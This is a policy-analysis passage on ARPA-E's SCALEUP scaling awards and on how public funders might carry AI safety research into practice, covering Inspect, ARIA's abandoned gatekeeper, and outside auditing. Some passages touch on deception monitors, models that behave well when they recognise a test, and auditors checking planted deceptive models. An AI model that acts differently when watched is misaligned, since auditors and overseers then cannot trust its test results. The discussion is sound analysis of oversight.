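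To get a waiver or a change to the terms, a company might promise to make certain products in the United States, invest in an American factory, or keep a set number of jobs in the country. The department has to agree that the waiver or change would help commercialize the technology and substantially benefit the US economy.

If a company breaks the condition, the department can demand ownership of the invention. If someone buys a controlling stake in a company that has rights to the invention, those rights are suspended until the department approves the deal in writing. This rule supports ARPA-E's aim of keeping inventions in the country. But venture investors usually make their money by selling the company, so the need for approval could put off some of the investors the program asks companies to attract.

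Nobody has measured the size of this effect. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, the Government Accountability Office reviewed the policy in 2024 and found that the department had no way to tell whether the wider requirement was increasing US manufacturing or making companies less willing to develop the inventions.

### The June 2026 audit

From July 2025 to February 2026, the Inspector General's auditors checked whether ARPA-E was enforcing the requirement. They looked at awards across the agency, not SCALEUP in particular. Besides the gaps in site visits and yearly reports, they found a weakness in how the department catches violations. Its lawyers investigate when a company reports that it is manufacturing abroad without permission, so a company that leaves this out of its report may never be investigated.

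Site visits are one way to catch such a company, because ARPA-E's staff can see where it makes its products. They may also notice inventions the company hasn't reported. Officials told the auditors that unreported inventions were a major risk, since the department can't enforce the requirement on an invention it doesn't know about. The auditors found no unreported inventions, although the gaps in site visits would have made any harder to spot.

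ARPA-E argued that agencies across the government accept these reports without checking them, and that iEdison, the federal database where companies file them, doesn't require checks. This is a fair defense against the charge that ARPA-E was unusually careless. Visiting every factory for ten years after an award would also be expensive, but staff could have spotted the missing yearly reports without any visits.

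In response to the audit, the agency has rewritten its policy to explain which projects most need a visit, when an online meeting is enough, and how staff should record what they find. It also plans to set out how it will check companies' reports and is working with the department's patent lawyers to identify which information is most useful and easiest to verify. One of its teams is already checking that the products in the reports exist, which is a sensible start but doesn't show which country they came from.

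SCALEUP gives companies a reason to report inventions, because a company that hides one to avoid the manufacturing requirement can't use it to apply for an award of up to $20 million. This incentive is strongest for companies that still need ARPA-E's money and weakest for those that have already found a manufacturer abroad.

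## What SCALEUP has achieved and whether it is needed

ARPA-E has announced 23 SCALEUP awards since 2020, worth about $276 million in total. At least two of the companies have since gone out of business. Another has opened a large factory and signed a supply deal that could be worth more than $1 billion. ARPA-E chose most of the others in 2022 or later, so it is too early to judge them.

### The awards so far

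Investors had pulled back during the pandemic, so ARPA-E let companies that had applied to its 2019 call argue that they needed money urgently. It announced two "Fast Track" winners, SCALEUP's first, in September 2020, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces $24 Million for Commercial Scaling* (2020). Seven more applicants to the same call won awards in January 2021, and Energy-Storage.news' *US$47m funding from US Department of Energy for disruptive tech* lists them.

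The later figures in the table come from Cooper's *DOE Selects 8 Companies to Commercialize Clean Energy Technologies* (2022), the Department of Energy (2024), and World Nuclear News' *Deep Isolation selected for new US federal support*.

| Announced | Recipients, with awards in millions of dollars | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Natron Energy 19.9, Bridger Photonics 4.6 | $24 million |
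| January 2021 | Sila 10, 24M 9, Switched Source 8.6, Ionic Materials 8, LongPath 5, Cambridge Electronics 4.3, AutoGrid 2.25 | $47 million |
| November 2022 | InventWood 20, Kent Houston Offshore Engineering 17.5, Niron Magnetics 17.5, Imagen Energy 12, Quidnet Energy 10, Via Separations 9.75, Ampaire 9, CorePower Magnetics 5 | $101 million |
| June 2024 | Ion Storage Systems 20, AeroShield 14.5, Antora Energy 14.5, Queens Carbon 14.5 | $63.5 million |
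| 2026 | Deep Isolation and Lithios | Up to $40 million |

There may be a 24th recipient, SkyCool Systems, which makes cooling panels for air conditioning. St. John's 2021 article *ARPA-E's new focus* lists the company as a recipient but doesn't give the award amount.

The awards have grown from an average of about $8 million in the first two announcements to $16 million in 2024 and as much as $20 million in 2026. Five of the 23 recipients work on lithium or sodium batteries and account for about a quarter of the money, which made the program vulnerable when the US battery market turned bad.

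### Natron Energy

Natron, the sodium-ion battery company that shut down in 2025, held a SCALEUP award of $19,883,951, more than a quarter of the money in the first two announcements.

The award was for battery trays that give data centers backup power. Natron planned to raise production from about 600 trays a year to 18,000, and then make and sell them continuously for six months. Its chief executive, Colin Wessells, said at ARPA-E's 2021 summit that investors could justify putting in more money if Natron could show how reliably its first production line ran and what each battery cost. The company could then copy the line up to 20 times in a much larger factory. He hoped to reach that point within about 18 months.

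Natron opened its factory in Holland, Michigan, about three years later, in spring 2024. By April 2025, ARPA-E had moved the award's end date from February 2024 to February 2026, according to HigherGov's *DEAR0001388*, a database record of the award.

The company closed five months before the new date. Latitude Media's *Facing liquidity problems, sodium-ion startup Natron Energy closes its doors* reports that Natron had raised more than $363 million since 2012, including $55.4 million in April 2025. By June, recent investors had frozen payments they were due to make. On August 27 the board gave up on raising new money, and Natron closed a week later, laying off 95 people and leaving $25 million of orders unfilled.

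Natron designed its trays for data centers and had orders to fill, so investors' declining interest in electric vehicles, which Grist blamed, can't be the whole explanation. The company could not raise enough cash to carry out those orders, according to its layoff notice, quoted in ESS News' *US sodium ion specialist Natron Energy ceases operations* (2025). Fudzilla's *Natron’s sodium-ion dream dies after 12 years* (2025), citing a North Carolina newspaper, reports that the orders also depended on a safety certification that usually takes months, and that investors would not wait for it.

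If that account is right, part of the problem was foreseeable, because a T2M plan should cover requirements like safety certification years ahead. A certification milestone would have shown ARPA-E how far behind the company was. Without certification, Natron could make batteries but could not achieve the sales figures that Wessells had said would persuade investors.

### Sila

Sila makes a silicon-based material for the anode, the part of a lithium-ion battery that holds the lithium when the battery is charged. Most anodes are graphite. Silicon can hold far more lithium but swells as it charges. Sila claims that its material swells about as little as graphite (Stumpf, *The Next Generation Of U.S.-Made EV Batteries Is Getting Closer To Reality*). The company received $10 million from SCALEUP to cut its costs and improve its production process.

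The company has since raised far larger sums. The Department of Energy gave it $100 million in 2022 for a plant in Moses Lake, Washington, and Sila planned to add more than $500 million of its own, according to *Moses Lake EV Battery Plant Supported by Cantwell-Championed Grant Program Breaks Ground*, from Sen. Cantwell's office. Sila (2025) announced in September that the plant had begun operating. By August 2026 the company was moving it into commercial production, according to AutoTechInsight's *Sila earns ISO 9001:2015 certification for Moses Lake manufacturing facility*.

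Investors put another $300 million into Sila in July 2026. In November, Panasonic agreed to buy Sila's material for the batteries it makes in the United States. Newsroom America's *Sila signs billion-dollar Panasonic anode deal* (2026) reports that a $1.4 billion loan from the Defense Department is a major part of the financing for production.

Sila is the clearest commercial success among the SCALEUP companies, but it is behind its supporters' expectations. Senator Cantwell's office had said the 2025 Mercedes G-Class would use its material and that the plant's first phase would supply 200,000 electric vehicles. Stumpf estimates that the plant can now supply about 26,000 a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sila raises $300M to fast-track gigascale anode production*, reports that no electric vehicle batteries had shipped by July 2026, although some consumer devices already use the material. The $1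 billion is also uncertain, because Panasonic has committed to buying tens of thousands of tons, but Stumpf describes purchases of more than $1 billion as an option.

SCALEUP's contribution is hard to judge. The Department of Energy called ARPA-E's early funding and the SCALEUP award "instrumental" to Sila's success. But when Sila won the award, it already had a pilot line and was about to start up a small factory. The $10 million was less than 2 percent of the money planned for Moses Lake. A small sum can matter a lot if it pays for the right test at the right time, but Sila would probably have found another way to pay for its test.

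### LongPath and 24M

LongPath, which detects methane leaks at oil and gas sites, had much less money behind it. Companies usually look for leaks through occasional inspections, so a large leak can go unnoticed for months. LongPath's sensors monitor sites continuously. Its $5 million SCALEUP award was for a network covering more than 850 sites across 700 square miles of the Permian Basin, the large oil field in the southwestern United States.

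Greg Rieker, a co-founder of LongPath, said at the 2021 summit that the service might cost customers more but would save them money on leaks, and that covering a wide area would let the company prove this. By June 2024, the Department of Energy's loan office had promised to lend LongPath $189 million if it met certain terms. That is almost 38 times the size of the SCALEUP award.

24M, a battery company spun out of MIT, received $9 million for a pilot line to make lightweight batteries that electric aircraft could use. It aimed for a cost below $70 per kilowatt-hour of storage. Newsroom America reports that 24M, by then a billion-dollar company, went bankrupt and shut down in the year before November 2026.

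### The proposal to triple the budget

The National Academies' 2026 committee recommended that Congress raise SCALEUP's funding from roughly $40 million a year to $120 million. Lowry reports that the increase should come on top of the agency's overall budget. The $40 million figure is consistent with the awards so far, which total $276 million from 2020 to 2026, or about $39 million a year. At the 2024 average of $16 million an award, $40 million pays for two or three awards a year, and $120 million would pay for seven or eight. At $20 million an award, those numbers would be two and six.

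The National Academies asked the committee to judge SCALEUP's effectiveness, but Lowry's reason for the increase is that energy companies have few other sources of money at this stage. This shortage is a good reason to think the awards could make a difference, but it doesn't show that they have.

LongPath best illustrates the committee's argument. Hiar quotes the committee's report as saying that ARPA-E's investments enable a "hand-off to funders with more resources", and the loan office is such a funder. The office had about $40 billion available in 2021, but a lender needs evidence that a company can repay. At that year's summit, the head of the loan office asked four SCALEUP winners how their awards would prepare them for a loan. LongPath went from a $5 million award to a conditional loan offer within about three years.

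Finding seven or eight good companies every year could be harder than finding the money. ARPA-E planned to make five to eight awards worth about $100 million in the round that ended in June 2024, but made four worth $63.5 million. It launched SCALEUP Ready in October 2024 and announced the first two winners about a year and a half later. Those awards totaled no more than $40 million of the $100 million allocated for 2025 and 2026.

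ARPA-E may have had too few strong applicants, needed the money elsewhere, or taken a long time to decide. Only companies building on an earlier ARPA-E invention can apply, so the pool is limited. Before tripling the budget, Congress should ask ARPA-E how many applicants it would have funded with more money.

### Whether private investors should pay

The first Trump administration argued that private companies were better placed than the government to commercialize energy technology. The current one defends its proposed cut to ARPA-E in more general terms. The Department of Energy told Grist that the cut "demonstrates fiscal discipline and a commitment to an efficient and effective federal government".

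The administration has not applied this argument consistently to scaling up. It has continued to fund SCALEUP while proposing a smaller ARPA-E, and its Defense Department is lending $1.4 billion to a SCALEUP recipient. China controls more than 90 percent of graphite production, and the government wants an American alternative whether or not investors would pay for one on their own.

Still, the argument has some force. Natron raised about 18 times its SCALEUP award from investors, and Sila's investors have also put in far more than ARPA-E did. Fervo, the geothermal company, got through the same stage without a SCALEUP award. Cody and Maxik report that ARPA-E gave Fervo $1.2 million in 2019 for underground sensing, but that it developed much of its core drilling technology with private capital. However, Fervo was adapting drilling methods that oil and gas companies already used, so investors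 could see that the basic techniques worked.

Other companies have less to show investors. Switched Source makes devices that control the flow of power on local electricity grids. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces an Additional $47 Million in Funding for Commercial Scaling* (2021), the company's critical next step was to demonstrate the devices on utilities' own networks, with outside experts measuring the results. A utility is unlikely to buy the devices before seeing such a test, and an investor has little reason to fund the test before a utility shows interest. An $8.6 million award can break this deadlock. SCALEUP money therefore probably does more for companies like Switched Source and LongPath than for those that already have wealthy backers.

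ARPA-E's figures for follow-on funding aren't enough to show what SCALEUP has achieved or whether it is needed. In its annual report to Congress for fiscal year 2022, ARPA-E (2024) counts any commercial money that others commit or provide after an award begins, if it supports work even indirectly related to the project. By this definition, the $55.4 million Natron raised in April 2025 could count in full, although the company closed five months later. Sila's $300 million could also count, whether or not SCALEUP had anything to do with it. Because the definition includes commitments, it could even cover money that investors promise and then withhold.

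### Picking winners

SCALEUP's officials pick winners, a practice that critics of public support for companies often oppose. According to Utility Dive, Jennifer Granholm, then the energy secretary, said the department had chosen the 2022 companies because it believed their products would be "transformational".

SCALEUP's early awards had mixed results. The two companies known to have failed, Natron and 24M, received about 40 percent of the money in the first two announcements. In June 2024, the Department of Energy cited Natron, LongPath and Sila as examples of what SCALEUP could do, and Natron closed a little over 14 months later.

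But private investors made the same mistake with much more money, putting hundreds of millions of dollars into Natron, in some cases only months before it closed. New energy companies often fail, and two known failures among nine companies, both in a difficult battery market, don't show whether officials choose better or worse than investors. Some failures are acceptable if the successes are valuable enough, but ARPA-E can't claim credit for Sila without also counting Natron.

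A more serious concern is that politics may influence which companies win. SCALEUP is open to every type of energy technology. In 2022 and 2024, under President Biden, the winners included companies working on floating wind turbines and low-carbon cement. The two winners in 2026, under President Trump, plan to extract lithium from American brines and dispose of nuclear waste in deep boreholes. With only two awards in 2026, this could be a coincidence, and both technologies may deserve the money. But the program's new emphasis on industrial resilience and domestic supply chains also suggests a political influence. A company that needs several years to prepare an application can't know which technologies the government will favor when it applies.

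The requirement for a commercial partner makes it harder for officials to fund a product simply because they like the idea, since an outside company also has to believe in the product. Deep Isolation's first customer, for example, is Westinghouse, which will help it seek federal certification for canisters to hold spent fuel from a small reactor that Westinghouse is developing.

### The effect on early research

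ARPA-E's notice for applicants describes SCALEUP as complementing the agency's "primary focus on early-stage transformational energy technologies", but a larger SCALEUP could compete with that work for money and attention.

The 2017 National Academies committee warned of a similar danger before SCALEUP existed. It said that pressing ARPA-E for short-term successes "would pose a significant risk of harming its efforts", as quoted by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. An agency that has to defend its budget every year has a reason to prefer factories, because they are easier to show to Congress than laboratory results.

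SCALEUP accounts for only 6 or 7 percent of the money ARPA-E has awarded since 2009, although its share is higher now. The proposal would add $80 million a year, enough for five SCALEUP awards at the 2024 average or about 32 ordinary awards at $2.5 million each. Five companies close to the market might produce more in the next few years, but early research depends on trying many ideas. Jennifer Gerbi, then ARPA-E's deputy director for technology, said in 2021 that disruptive change takes "a lot of shots on goal" and that many of them will miss.

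The committee's condition that the money be additional is therefore essential. If Congress gave ARPA-E only the White House's 2027 request and still put $120 million into SCALEUP, the program would take three-quarters of the agency's $160.3 million for projects, leaving $40 million for about 16 ordinary awards. SCALEUP would eventually run short of candidates too, because it can only fund inventions from earlier ARPA-E projects.

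Such a squeeze could well happen, since even the House bill for 2027 would give ARPA-E less than it had in 2026. Unless Congress increases ARPA-E's total budget, it would be better to keep SCALEUP at about its present size.

### Comparing winners with unfunded finalists

Companies that nearly won, such as the finalists ARPA-E turned down in the 2023 round, could help show what would have happened to the winners without the awards. These finalists are a better comparison than rejected applicants in general because, like the winners, they had built on an ARPA-E invention, found a commercial partner and passed the earlier reviews.

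As with ordinary awards, any gap between the two groups could come partly from ARPA-E choosing stronger companies. But it could also understate the effect of the awards, because ARPA-E may favor companies that are unlikely to find money elsewhere and would have done worse without help.

However, by the standard formula used earlier for the advisor trial, researchers would need about 55 companies in each group to detect a rise from 50 percent to 75 percent. With the 23 winners so far and an equal number of finalists, they could detect only a very large difference, such as 30 percent against 70 percent. ARPA-E would need about 13 more years to reach 55 winners at two or three awards a year, but only a little over four at seven or eight a year, so a larger program would also be easier to evaluate.

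ARPA-E could get evidence sooner on whether its awards are needed by using the applications it already holds. For every finalist it turned down in 2023, the agency could compare the company's forecast of its finances without an award to what the company actually raised and sold. If most did much better than predicted, applicants are exaggerating their need, and ARPA-E should give such forecasts less weight. If most ran out of money as predicted, the case for more awards would be much stronger.

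The agency could also find out who owns each finalist's technology now. That would test its claim that foreign competitors take over the inventions that American investors leave behind.

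## What it means for AI safety research to reach practice

AI safety research has reached practice when people who build, test or check AI systems use it in their ordinary work. A published paper isn't enough, and neither is a trial that a company runs once and drops. A sale makes it easy to recognize when an energy device has reached practice, but safety research can be in daily use without anyone having paid for it.

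### Four forms of use

AI safety research reaches practice most visibly in the tests that developers and governments run before a model's release. Such a test might measure how much of a cyberattack the model can carry out without help, and a worrying score could delay the release or lead the developer to add safeguards.

Adopting a training method changes more of the developer's work. If researchers find a way to make a model less likely to deceive its users, the developer has to add the method to its training code and accept any loss of performance.

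Auditors and other outsiders might use a software tool to examine models they did not build. A standards body or group of companies might also write a method into a standard, a document that sets requirements for everyone who follows it. A standard can spread a test quickly, but people first have to agree that the test works.

Some adoption is hard to observe. Standards are public, and users of open-source software leave traces such as bug reports and contributed code. But companies usually keep their training recipes secret, so a research team may never learn that a developer used its method, and its funder might record a success as a failure. Adoption alone also doesn't show that any system became safer, because a company can run a test and ignore the result.

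### Free methods and few buyers

Much safety research is free to use, but price, which dominates ARPA-E's work, still matters because a free method can be expensive to adopt. Suppose a university publishes a way to monitor a model for signs of deception, and the monitoring adds 5 percent to the cost of running the model. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay $50 million a year to use it. If the team learned to monitor only the riskiest tenth of the traffic, the cost would fall to about $5 million. Techno-economic analysis could therefore be as useful here as it is for a transistor, although it would measure the user's costs rather than a selling price.

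AI safety research may also produce nothing to sell. A team with a free method has no sales to show an investor, and nobody has a commercial reason to maintain the method after the grant ends. Some safety work, such as testing services or monitoring software, does suit a company.

Only a handful of companies would use methods for training the most advanced models. If three of them turn down a safety team's method, the team may have lost half its market, whereas a membrane maker that fails to persuade one factory can try hundreds of others. The team does at least know which companies to approach. DARPA's inventions also have a few known users, the armed services, but DARPA and the services both belong to the Defense Department. A public funder of safety research is outside the companies that would use its results. Those companies also employ their own safety researchers, who may already have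 something similar.

AI developers also have less incentive to adopt safety research than most customers have to adopt a new technology. A carmaker that buys a better battery gets the benefit itself, but a developer that delays a release to run another test bears the whole cost while much of the benefit goes to the public. Buyers of low-carbon steel face the same problem.

### What public funders pay for now

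The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports a first round of over £27 million for more than 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000.

AISI considered how researchers' work might reach users when it chose which researchers to fund. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists "actionability" among the criteria for assessing more than 800 applications. AISI's staff then worked with the 101 shortlisted applicants on their budgets, plans and "theory of change", an account of how the work would lead to the effect they wanted. This resembles a first draft of a T2M plan.

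Grantees can get computing credits and talk regularly with an AISI researcher, and some can get venture capital from private funders. Digit reported at the 2025 launch that up to £5 million of cloud computing credits would be available.

Some of the fund's backers are also its likely users. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are members of the coalition. Their involvement could make the research more likely to be used, since companies have a reason to follow research they support. It could also steer the fund toward research that suits them, although AISI used expert reviewers and a moderation board to assess the full proposals.

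When AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, it planned to open another round that summer. It has since closed applications and says a similar program is unlikely this year, though it expects to run other academic grants. A team whose first project succeeded therefore can't count on a second grant from the same fund. AISI also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project from a total of £5 million for research on security threats, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

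Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is closer to ARPA-E, because its program directors have wide freedom to choose and redirect research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program runs from mid-2024 to late 2027 and works on formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Ammann's May 2026 program thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, describes three routes to impact: funded teams build verified systems that real users can evaluate, other people build on the program's open-source tools, and the results change what engineers and governments think is possible.

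Ammann, who directs the program, also lists as an open question how the tools will get the maintenance, documentation and community of contributors they will need after the program ends. The program had about 19 months left at that point, whereas an ARPA-E team has to write its first T2M plan before it gets any money.

ARIA does plan for users elsewhere in the program. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes a funded team that interviewed more than 80 people working in drug supply chains before choosing which uses to pursue. A later version of the page invites teams to build secure software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a central partner attacks each system to look for flaws. ARIA supports the teams "toward real-world adoption". In an earlier call, ARIA judged applicants partly on whether they could bring their work to large-scale deployment, either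 themselves or through others.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, mostly does the testing itself. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under renegotiated terms.

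CAISI has access that university researchers lack. Developers often give it versions of their models with fewer safeguards so that it can measure what the models can do. But developers don't have to act on the results, so a CAISI test can reach practice without affecting a release.

The National Science Foundation mainly funds university research. In 2023 it started a program on the safety of machine-learning systems, partly with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. The foundation's I-Corps course can help safety researchers who want to start a company. Its Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems program, launched in 2022 to turn open-source research projects into lasting ones, is a better fit for free software.

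DARPA's HACMS program developed formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, with a military user in view. Ammann writes that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the proofs took much more work as systems grew, which limited their use. ARIA, whose chief executive Kathleen Fisher led HACMS, hopes that AI can now do much of this work.

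### Inspect, a tool that spread

Inspect is software for testing AI models. Researchers use it to give a model tasks, run them many times, score the answers and keep a detailed log that others can check. AISI built it for its own evaluations and released it as open source in May 2024. The software developer JJ Allaire created it during a sabbatical at AISI, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025).

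Before Inspect, testing groups often wrote their own software. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, had run tens of thousands of samples on its own system. Moving its existing tests to Inspect could take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo would also lose control over design decisions and might have to wait for features it needed.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo switched anyway. During a three-month trial, Inspect handled all of Apollo's existing uses. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can run code without damaging anything else. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and many of the features Apollo requested were ready by the next morning.

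That responsiveness probably mattered as much as the software. Apollo was deciding whether to commit to years of depending on a government team, and the trial gave it evidence of how the team would behave. Apollo concluded that AISI would maintain Inspect for "at least a few years".

Other users followed. AISI counts more than 240 contributors to the main software and says other government institutions use it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Husain also lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as users. AISI chose its own testimonials, and Husain was introducing a talk by Inspect's creator, so both had reason to praise Inspect. Apollo's account is better evidence because it includes the arguments against switching and explains what changed Apollo's mind.

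Inspect still needs money and labor. According to IT Brief UK, it is now hosted by Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded. The article also reports that Anthropic gave its testing tool, Petri, to Meridian so that outsiders would see the results as independent of any one developer. Donations have paid for some of Inspect's upkeep. *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a report on the crowdfunding site Manifund, describes a programmer who planned to work on Inspect and related software for two months and stayed for seven. Meridian and the other maintainers accepted 56 of the programmer's changes.

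### ARIA's gatekeeper, a plan that did not

ARIA's original aim for Safeguarded AI, published in early 2024, was to change how developers release powerful AI. Users would reach a model only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets the model's output through when that output is mathematically guaranteed to meet agreed safety requirements. ARIA wanted to demonstrate this in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, to help build agreement that powerful AI should be released only this way.

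ARIA planned to give £18 million to one nonprofit for the machine learning part of the work. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025), the winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

In November 2025 ARIA dropped the £18 million award and moved the money to its open-source tools. David Dalrymple, then the program director, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the latest models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He now thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the capabilities the award was meant to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have selected nobody.

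ARIA also dropped its plans to demonstrate the gatekeeper in physical systems such as energy networks. It said rapid progress had disproved the idea that developers might keep the riskiest AI from being openly available. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The program now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The gatekeeper case shows that some methods are much harder to adopt than others. Apollo could switch to Inspect by itself and save its own staff months of work. A developer that adopted a gatekeeper would have restricted its own models while rivals kept selling unrestricted ones, and most of the benefit would have gone to everyone else. Adoption would have needed many companies or governments to agree at about the same time. No developer ever had a finished gatekeeper, so the case doesn't show that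 a working method failed to find users.

AISI was also Inspect's first user, so the software had to work for a testing team before anyone else tried it, but the gatekeeper's intended users were mostly outside the program. ARIA's response was sensible, because its tools, like Inspect, can be useful to one software team at a time.

### What scaling up would mean

For an energy device, scaling up means making more of it at lower cost. Safety researchers can copy a method for free, so the hard part is showing that it works on the systems that matter. A training method would typically go through three steps. Researchers first show that it works on a small model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download. They or others then repeat the result on a large model. Finally, a developer makes the method part of how it trains its own models.

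The large-model step is necessary because results from small models may not carry over. A method that stops a small model from deceiving users might only teach a more capable model to hide its deception better. The method might also damage the large model's other abilities, which would matter much more to a company that sells access to it.

A rough calculation shows what the steps might cost. The amount of computing needed to train a model is approximately:

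operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For example, a team might test its method by further training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens, which would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 33 hours and cost $100 to rent at $3 an hour. The same run on a model with 400 billion parameters would cost 50 times as much, or $5,000.

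A single run would cost little, about $100 for the small model and $5,000 for the large one, but researchers need many runs to compare versions of a method and rule out luck. With 200 runs, computing would cost $20,000 for the small model and $1 million for the large one. The large model also has to run across many chips, which takes specialized engineers. At $300,000 per person per year, two researchers working on the small model for a year would cost $600,000, and six engineers working on the large one for two years would cost $3.6 million.

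| Step | Computing | Staff | Access | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model | $20,000 | $600,000 | Anyone can download the model | Public and charitable grants |
| Large model | $1 million | $3.6 million | A large open model, or a developer's permission | Developers, for their own methods; outside teams may get some computing credits |
| Developer's own process | New runs for each model | The developer's engineers | Private training code and data | The developer |

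The small-model step costs $620,000 in total, which is within the range of the Alignment Project's grants. Some of the projects it funds go beyond that step. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have a grant to test a more predictable way of training models "at meaningful scale" and to find out whether it helps people steer the result.

The large-model estimate is $4.6 million, several times the Alignment Project's maximum, and assumes that the team adjusts a finished model. If the method instead changed how the model was trained from the start, a single run on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $75 million, so only a developer or a very large public computing program could test it in full.

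The cost of the developer's step is the hardest to estimate from outside the company. A few engineers working for six months might cost $600,000, but the company could lose more from a later release, a slightly worse product, or extra computing every time somebody uses the model.

A test takes a different path to practice because it doesn't involve training a model. Computing may cost little, but the team needs access to the latest models, preferably versions without safeguards. CAISI gets this through its agreements. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers need to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks. A university team with a promising test may do better to hand it to one of these evaluators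 than to seek access itself.

### Where a follow-on award would fit

A SCALEUP-style award would fit the large-model step. The smallest SCALEUP award is $5 million, close to the $4.6 million estimate, and a small-model result corresponds roughly to the prototype that ARPA-E requires. The award could pay for the engineers and computing, software that others can run, and a separate team to repeat the result. It should also fund a measurement of what the method costs its users, since that may determine whether they adopt it.

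SCALEUP's conditions would need to change to suit AI safety research. A patent requirement makes little sense for a method that its inventors want everyone to copy. The commercial partner could be an AI developer, a government testing body or an auditor, and it would state in advance what result would persuade it to use the method. A developer could contribute computing or access to its models as its cost share.

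The strongest objection is that public money may fund work that companies would do anyway. Developers can easily afford a few million dollars, and they will probably scale a method themselves if it clearly improves their products. Public money would make more difference where companies have little reason to pay, such as for tests that might embarrass them or comparisons of rival companies' methods. It would also help to fund independent evidence for regulators, who would find a company's own tests less convincing.

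ARIA's canceled £18 million award was for a single team over two years, much like a SCALEUP award, and progress overtook the plan before the work began. SCALEUP's 2023 round was due to take about 14 months, by which time an AI method could be obsolete or unnecessary. A safety version would need quicker decisions and shorter stages, like ARIA's quarterly reviews and eight-week sprints. Before making an award, the funder should also ask whether the method would still be useful if the next models were much more capable. A better test for deception probably would be, but a special-purpose model for writing proofs might not.

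Some successful tools need money for maintenance rather than expansion. Four engineers maintaining a tool like Inspect would cost about $1.2 million a year at the same hypothetical rate, less than a quarter of the smallest SCALEUP award. A funder that paid only for large new projects could miss one of the cheapest ways to keep research in use.

### Auditors as possible users

Outside auditors could become a new group of users of AI safety research. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee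 the results.

In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also promised to put minimum standards in place for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

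An auditor judging whether a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model needs a way to test that monitoring, and has little reason to invent one if a good free method exists. Auditors may also work for several developers, so persuading one auditor to use a method could bring it to more than one company. Auditors could tell public funders which controls they were unable to check, much as a utility might tell an ARPA-E team what data it needs before buying a transformer.

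How much they will want from researchers depends on how demanding the audits are. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells this type of assessment and could gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A company could hire a friendly firm to check a narrow list of controls, and that firm would have no reason to use a test that might upset its client.

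*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and more than 30 other researchers, offers a stricter definition. It requires auditors to verify developers' safety claims using deep access to non-public information, and sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if someone were trying to deceive the auditor. The researchers recommend the lowest level as the baseline for advanced AI generally. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes this level as roughly what happens already, so such audits might create little demand for new methods. The higher levels would create more demand, because an auditor can't rely on a test that a model might recognize and behave well for.

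For auditors, the large-model step should therefore include evidence that a test catches real problems. A team could train 20 large models, deliberately make ten deceptive, and have an auditor try to identify those ten. If the auditor finds nine of them and wrongly flags one of the others, both the auditor and the developer have some idea of how far to trust the test's results.

No new public award could produce this in time for the first audits, which will have to rely on existing tools such as Inspect. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so a test shown to work later could still be added to those standards.

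## Whether embedded advisors would help AI safety research

A public funder of AI safety research could copy ARPA-E by hiring a few advisors to work alongside its research teams from the start. The advisors would find out who might use each team's results, what those users need and what would persuade them to try something new. Most safety methods are free, so the advisors would spend more time looking for users than for investors.

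The argument for hiring them has five steps:

1. Publicly funded safety research produces useful results that nobody uses.
2. One reason is that nobody has the job of finding users and learning what they need.
3. An advisor can improve matters without having any power over AI developers.
4. A public agency can hire suitable people on public pay and keep them free of conflicts of interest.
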